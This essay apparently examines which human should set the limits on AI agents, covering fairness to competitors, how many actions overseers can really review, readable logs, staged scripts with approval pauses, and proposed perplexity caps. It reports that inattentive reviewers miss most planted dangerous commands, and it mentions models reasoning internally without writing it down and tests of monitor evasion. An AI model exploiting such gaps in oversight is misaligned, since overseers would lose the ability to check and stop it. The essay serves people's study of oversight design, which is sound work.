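A site or an office that treats an agent as its user's tool may still not know what number to set as the limit. The manager has so far taken numbers from the two clerks who correct records. That makes sense if the limit is meant to protect the clerks. But it may be meant to let somebody check the assistant's work as it happens, or understand it a month later, and the people who do this may not be the clerks.

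### Rivals and their permitted tools

Canaan and colleagues write that people usually call a contest in sport or games unfair when circumstances that should not affect it substantially favour one side. Chess would be unfair if players got better pieces for lifting heavier weights, but people don't consider weightlifting unfair to the weak.

The seven dimensions that Canaan and colleagues list cover the circumstances people complain about when they play against a program. Tools can change all seven for a human player too, though they supply experience and common sense only loosely speaking.

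| Dimension | What the two sides may not share | A tool that changes it for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What they can perceive | A script that highlights objects on the screen |
| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | A macro |
| Experience | Time spent playing | A model trained on other people's games |
| Knowledge | Facts and tables that others compiled | An opening book or a search box |
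| Computing power | Capacity to work through possibilities | A chess engine |
| Psychological states | Fatigue, fear and anxiety | A trigger that keeps watch overnight |
| Common sense | Everyday knowledge, such as that dragons are dangerous | An AI model that explains an unfamiliar situation |

When people play each other, organisers openly regulate input and output, such as through weight classes, and treat differences in the other five dimensions as part of a player's skill. But most competitions ban tools that supply the same things from outside. For example, a chess player may memorise a table of openings but may not bring it to the board.

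This distinction doesn't hold for a program, because its table is part of it. Deep Blue used stored openings and endgames against Kasparov, and its team prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected. Canaan and colleagues ask whether a human opponent should get the same tables, or a chance to study the program's games and perhaps its source code. An organiser who allowed this would make the match fairer by equipping the person better, without slowing the program.

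They conclude that complete fairness would require a program essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. But a behavioural limit only has to remove the advantages that the rules of the contest already deny to people, so the reference human is the person the agent competes with, equipped as those rules allow. Valve has banned Snap Tap keyboards in Counter-Strike 2, so that person plays without one. In chess, the person may use an engine in correspondence games but not in face-to-face games.

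Some competitors will not own every tool the rules allow. Their complaint about the rules is reasonable, but it would be just as strong if a human opponent had the tool. Slowing only the agent would not narrow the gap between people who have the tool and people who don't.

In the office, nobody competes with the assistant, so the manager doesn't need to slow it down for fairness. That would change if the company paid clerks for each record and the assistant took work from the same queue. The fair reference would then be the second clerk, who processes 1,800 records an hour, if the company lets clerks run scripts, or the first clerk, who processes 90, if it forbids them. Neither limit guarantees the clerks an income. To guarantee one, the company has to reserve some of the records for them.

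### The person who checks the work

An overseer needs time to see what an agent has done, judge it and stop the agent if necessary. The clerks' speed is a poor guide to how much time that takes, because checking can be much quicker or much slower than doing the task. Anyone can issue a refund in seconds, but finding out whether the customer deserved it may take ten minutes.

Suppose N agents each perform a actions an hour and a share s of those actions needs review. Together they create N × a × s reviews an hour. If there are R reviewers and each can complete v reviews an hour, the reviewers keep up only if

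N × a × s ≤ R × v

If agents act faster than reviewers can check, the backlog grows every hour by the difference. A reviewer who must check every action and can handle 60 an hour limits all the agents together to 60 an hour. If a single assistant takes 90 actions an hour, the first clerk's pace, 240 are still waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. Somebody then has to delay them or let them through unchecked.

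The manager can hire more reviewers or reduce the share of actions that needs review. A filter that picks out the risky actions might send only 5% of them to the reviewer. A reviewer who can check 60 actions an hour then allows the agent 60 / 0.05 = 1,200 actions an hour, which is also Wikipedia's normal ceiling for bots. However, nobody reviews the harmful actions the filter misses.

The condition also assumes that reviewers look carefully. The most detailed evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask users before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line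 version had written rules pre-approving some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

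An automatic filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). People blocked only six that the filter allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943 (89.6%). The people added almost nothing measurable, as did the finalists in correspondence chess.

Anthropic was defending its decision to make the filter the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than ordinary users to be careful. But even people three times as careful would have missed more than half of the dangerous commands.

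Users seem to pay more attention to plans, since they reject 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they are at least reading it. A reviewer may do better with a few decisions about whole tasks than with hundreds about single commands. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in which the choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. This suggests that the manager should restrict what the assistant may attempt before deciding how closely someone should watch it.

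How much a filter helps also depends on the reviewer's attention. The table uses an assumed error rate of one action in 100 and Anthropic's rates of 89% for the filter and 13.6% for an inattentive reviewer, although refunds may be easier or harder to judge than coding commands.

| Arrangement | Actions an hour | Wrong actions an hour | Wrong actions that get past a perfect reviewer | Wrong actions that get past an inattentive reviewer |
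|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks everything | 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Filter sends 5% to the reviewer | 1,200 | 12 | 1.3 | 10.5 |
| Filter blocks that 5% itself | 1,200 | 12 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The second arrangement fails if the reviewer is inattentive and approves most of what the filter flags. The reviewer would probably pay closer attention than that, because more than one in six flagged actions would be wrong. Automatic blocking avoids the problem but also stops about 49 correct actions an hour.

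So v should be the number of requests a person can review in an hour while still noticing mistakes, which may be far lower than the number of times they can click "approve". The manager can measure v as Anthropic did, by planting known mistakes among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches at different speeds.

The overseer is also the reference human in European law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remember that people tend to rely on such systems too much, override its output, and stop it safely. The article sets no maximum speed, but oversight would hardly be effective if one person had to judge 1,200 applicants an hour.

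When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Each match therefore needs two reviews, so s is 2 in the review condition.

Article 14 also mentions interface tools, so the overseer it describes has equipment. There must be some bound on which tools count. If an AI model reviews every action and the person accepts all its judgments, the condition permits any speed, and the limit restricts nothing, like one based on chess players with engines.

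### The person who reads the record

Long after an agent has finished, an auditor, a clerk who takes over the file, or a customer who did not get a refund may need to work out what it did. They can no longer stop the agent, so its speed hardly matters to them. They need a record short and clear enough to follow.

If the assistant corrects 300 records through the record form, its log contains 1,200 clicks and typed entries. At five seconds each, reading them takes 100 minutes. Making the assistant spend 200 minutes on the job instead of ten would not shorten the log. A 20-line script that applies one rule to the whole file might take the second clerk five minutes to read, however fast it ran, but the first clerk might not understand it.

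A slow agent can also be opaque. Suppose the assistant decides one refund an hour and records only "approved" or "refused". A person could keep up with its decisions but couldn't tell a customer why a refund was refused. Asking the assistant to record its reasons helps only if it records the ones that affected the decision. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges that stronger models can do more reasoning internally without writing it down, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

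Ordinary logs are hard to follow even for people who know they are being tested on their understanding. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) used ten records of real coding sessions, with one multiple-choice question about each on what the agent had done, where it went wrong or why. Participants answered 76% of the questions correctly from the coding tool's own log and 95% from a visual display. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 80% to 93%, in a study with eight people. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people also understood a finished run better from a view of its workflow than from the chat.

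The researchers tested displays they had designed themselves, so other displays may help less. Answering a question about an error is also much easier than noticing one that nobody has mentioned. In one task from *From Review to Reuse*, an agent reading a CV accepted a fictional location as a real place in Europe. A reader could follow every step of that record and still miss the mistake.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people felt overwhelmed by long lists of an agent's actions and missed errors in them. Summarising groups of steps shortened the lists but could hide the errors. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. Many participants did the agent's task themselves in a browser, which is a good check but defeats the purpose of having an agent.

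For legibility, the reference human is the particular person who will read the agent's record, with or without a summary. A customer may need only one accurate sentence about a refund, while an auditor needs every entry and a way to search them. The manager can test whether a record is good enough by giving a few such readers a version that contains known mistakes and asking them what happened.

### A script that nobody can stop

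Suppose the company pays its clerks per record and lets them run scripts. The assistant writes a 20-line script that corrects 300 records in three seconds. The second clerk could have run the same script, so the assistant has no unfair advantage. The script is also easy to read. But by the time an overseer notices a wrong change and finds the stop button, the script has changed every record.

Dividing the script's work into stages is better for both the overseer and the reader than making the assistant use the record form at the first clerk's pace. Using the form at that pace would let an overseer stop the assistant after a few mistakes, but it would give the reader 1,200 log entries instead of 20 lines.

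| Method | Fair to clerks who may run scripts | Overseer can stop it in time | Reader can follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, all at once | Yes | No | Yes, if they can read code |
| Record form, 90 records an hour | Yes | Yes | Only with much effort |
| Script, ten records and then a pause for approval | Yes | Yes, before the other 290 | Yes, if they can read code |

The pause helps more when mistakes are common. If the script's rule is wrong for 30% of the records, ten records picked at random will include at least one mistake about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the rule is wrong for 5%, the chance falls to 40%, and the overseer would have to check about 60 records to raise it to 95%. A short pause is therefore likely to catch a bad rule but may well miss the occasional customer number in which the letter O was correct.

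The overseer probably needs to check only a small sample of postcodes, because they are easy to restore. The overseer should approve each refund before it is paid, even though it would be fair to expect the clerks to compete with a faster assistant. Running the assistant more slowly does not wrong the clerks, because a fair limit is only a maximum.

### Smarter than which people?

In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, whatever it is doing, so there is no obvious competitor, overseer or reader to compare it with. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests *perplexity* as a measure, alongside other evaluations.

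Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and give each possible next token a probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = 2^L, where L = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ pᵢ

Researchers call L the *loss*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

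Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own figures eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki gives no score for a human, but he wants developers to agree on a perplexity level they will not pass until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

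In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. The players were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. A far smaller model also beat every player. Seven people kept going for about five hours and still scored close to the average.

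Human perplexity is harder to measure because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people judged which of two tokens was more likely to be the real one, and the team estimated perplexity from their answers. People again did worse than small models, partly because they are bad at expressing their confidence as a percentage. The team concluded that human perplexity is high but had no good way to measure it precisely.

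An unaided human is useless as a reference for this limit because models passed that level years ago, and a cap anywhere near it would forbid every system now in use.

A person with tools could get almost any score. OpenAI's figures come from its own code, so an engineer who wrote part of that code would predict it better than a stranger. An engineer who could search the files could look up each token and score a perfect 1. A person with a language model could copy its probabilities and get the same score as the model.

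The proposal makes more sense if the human it refers to is an overseer. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, roughly how well people can monitor what a model is doing. Perplexity would then track the models' progress, and when developers may continue would depend on how well overseers can monitor the models. Nobody would need to know a human's perplexity, but the rules would have to specify which monitoring tools the overseers use and how well those tools work, because better tools would raise the limit.

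Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published his company's own curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It describes a model after *pretraining*, when it has learned to predict text, so it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code.

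*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this argument. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

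Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining could push them to use more reinforcement learning, possibly making training less safe. He prefers to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

These figures are strong evidence against a cap on loss alone. They are weaker evidence against OpenAI's proposal, because it would also use other evaluations and Pachocki had already listed the omission of later training as a weakness. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also depend on the dataset and on how a model divides text into tokens, so companies cannot simply compare their numbers.

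Kaplan's capability score would be easier to compare with human performance, because researchers can give people many of the same tests. The researchers would then have to decide whether to let those people use a search engine or an AI assistant.

### Limits that follow from harm

Some rules for agents don't refer to a human at all. The filter in Claude Code checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, regardless of how fast the agent works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed mandatory tests focused on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and a regulator that could ban the release of models found too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

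If the aim is to prevent harm, perhaps every limit should be based directly on harm instead of copying a human. A person can do terrible damage at human speed, and a program can do some jobs safely a thousand times faster than any person.

The manager can set limits on many actions without knowing how fast a human works. A rule against deleting the customer database doesn't depend on how fast a clerk types, and capping the assistant at the clerk's speed would not prevent the deletion. But the harm from a fault often depends on how quickly people respond. If a faulty assistant loses d dollars an hour and people need t hours to notice and stop it, the company loses d × t dollars. To lose no more than M dollars, the company must keep d at or below M/t.

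Suppose the company can accept a loss of $500 and its overseer usually notices a problem within two hours. The assistant may then pay out at most $250 an hour in refunds, which keeps the loss within $500 over those two hours even if every refund is wrong. If an alert reduces the delay to 15 minutes, the limit rises to $2,000 an hour. The $500 is based on harm, but the hourly limit also depends on how quickly a particular person, with the tools they have, notices a problem.

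Unfairness depends even more directly on people. A fan who loses a concert ticket to a fast program loses no more than if another fan had bought it. To judge whether the program's speed was unfair, we need to know how fast fans click and what software the seller lets them use.

The harm-based view does hold where no such person exists. The manager has no reason to copy either clerk if nobody competes with the assistant, the record is clear, and the company can easily undo the assistant's mistakes before they cause trouble. In that case, the assistant may as well correct the postcodes in three seconds.
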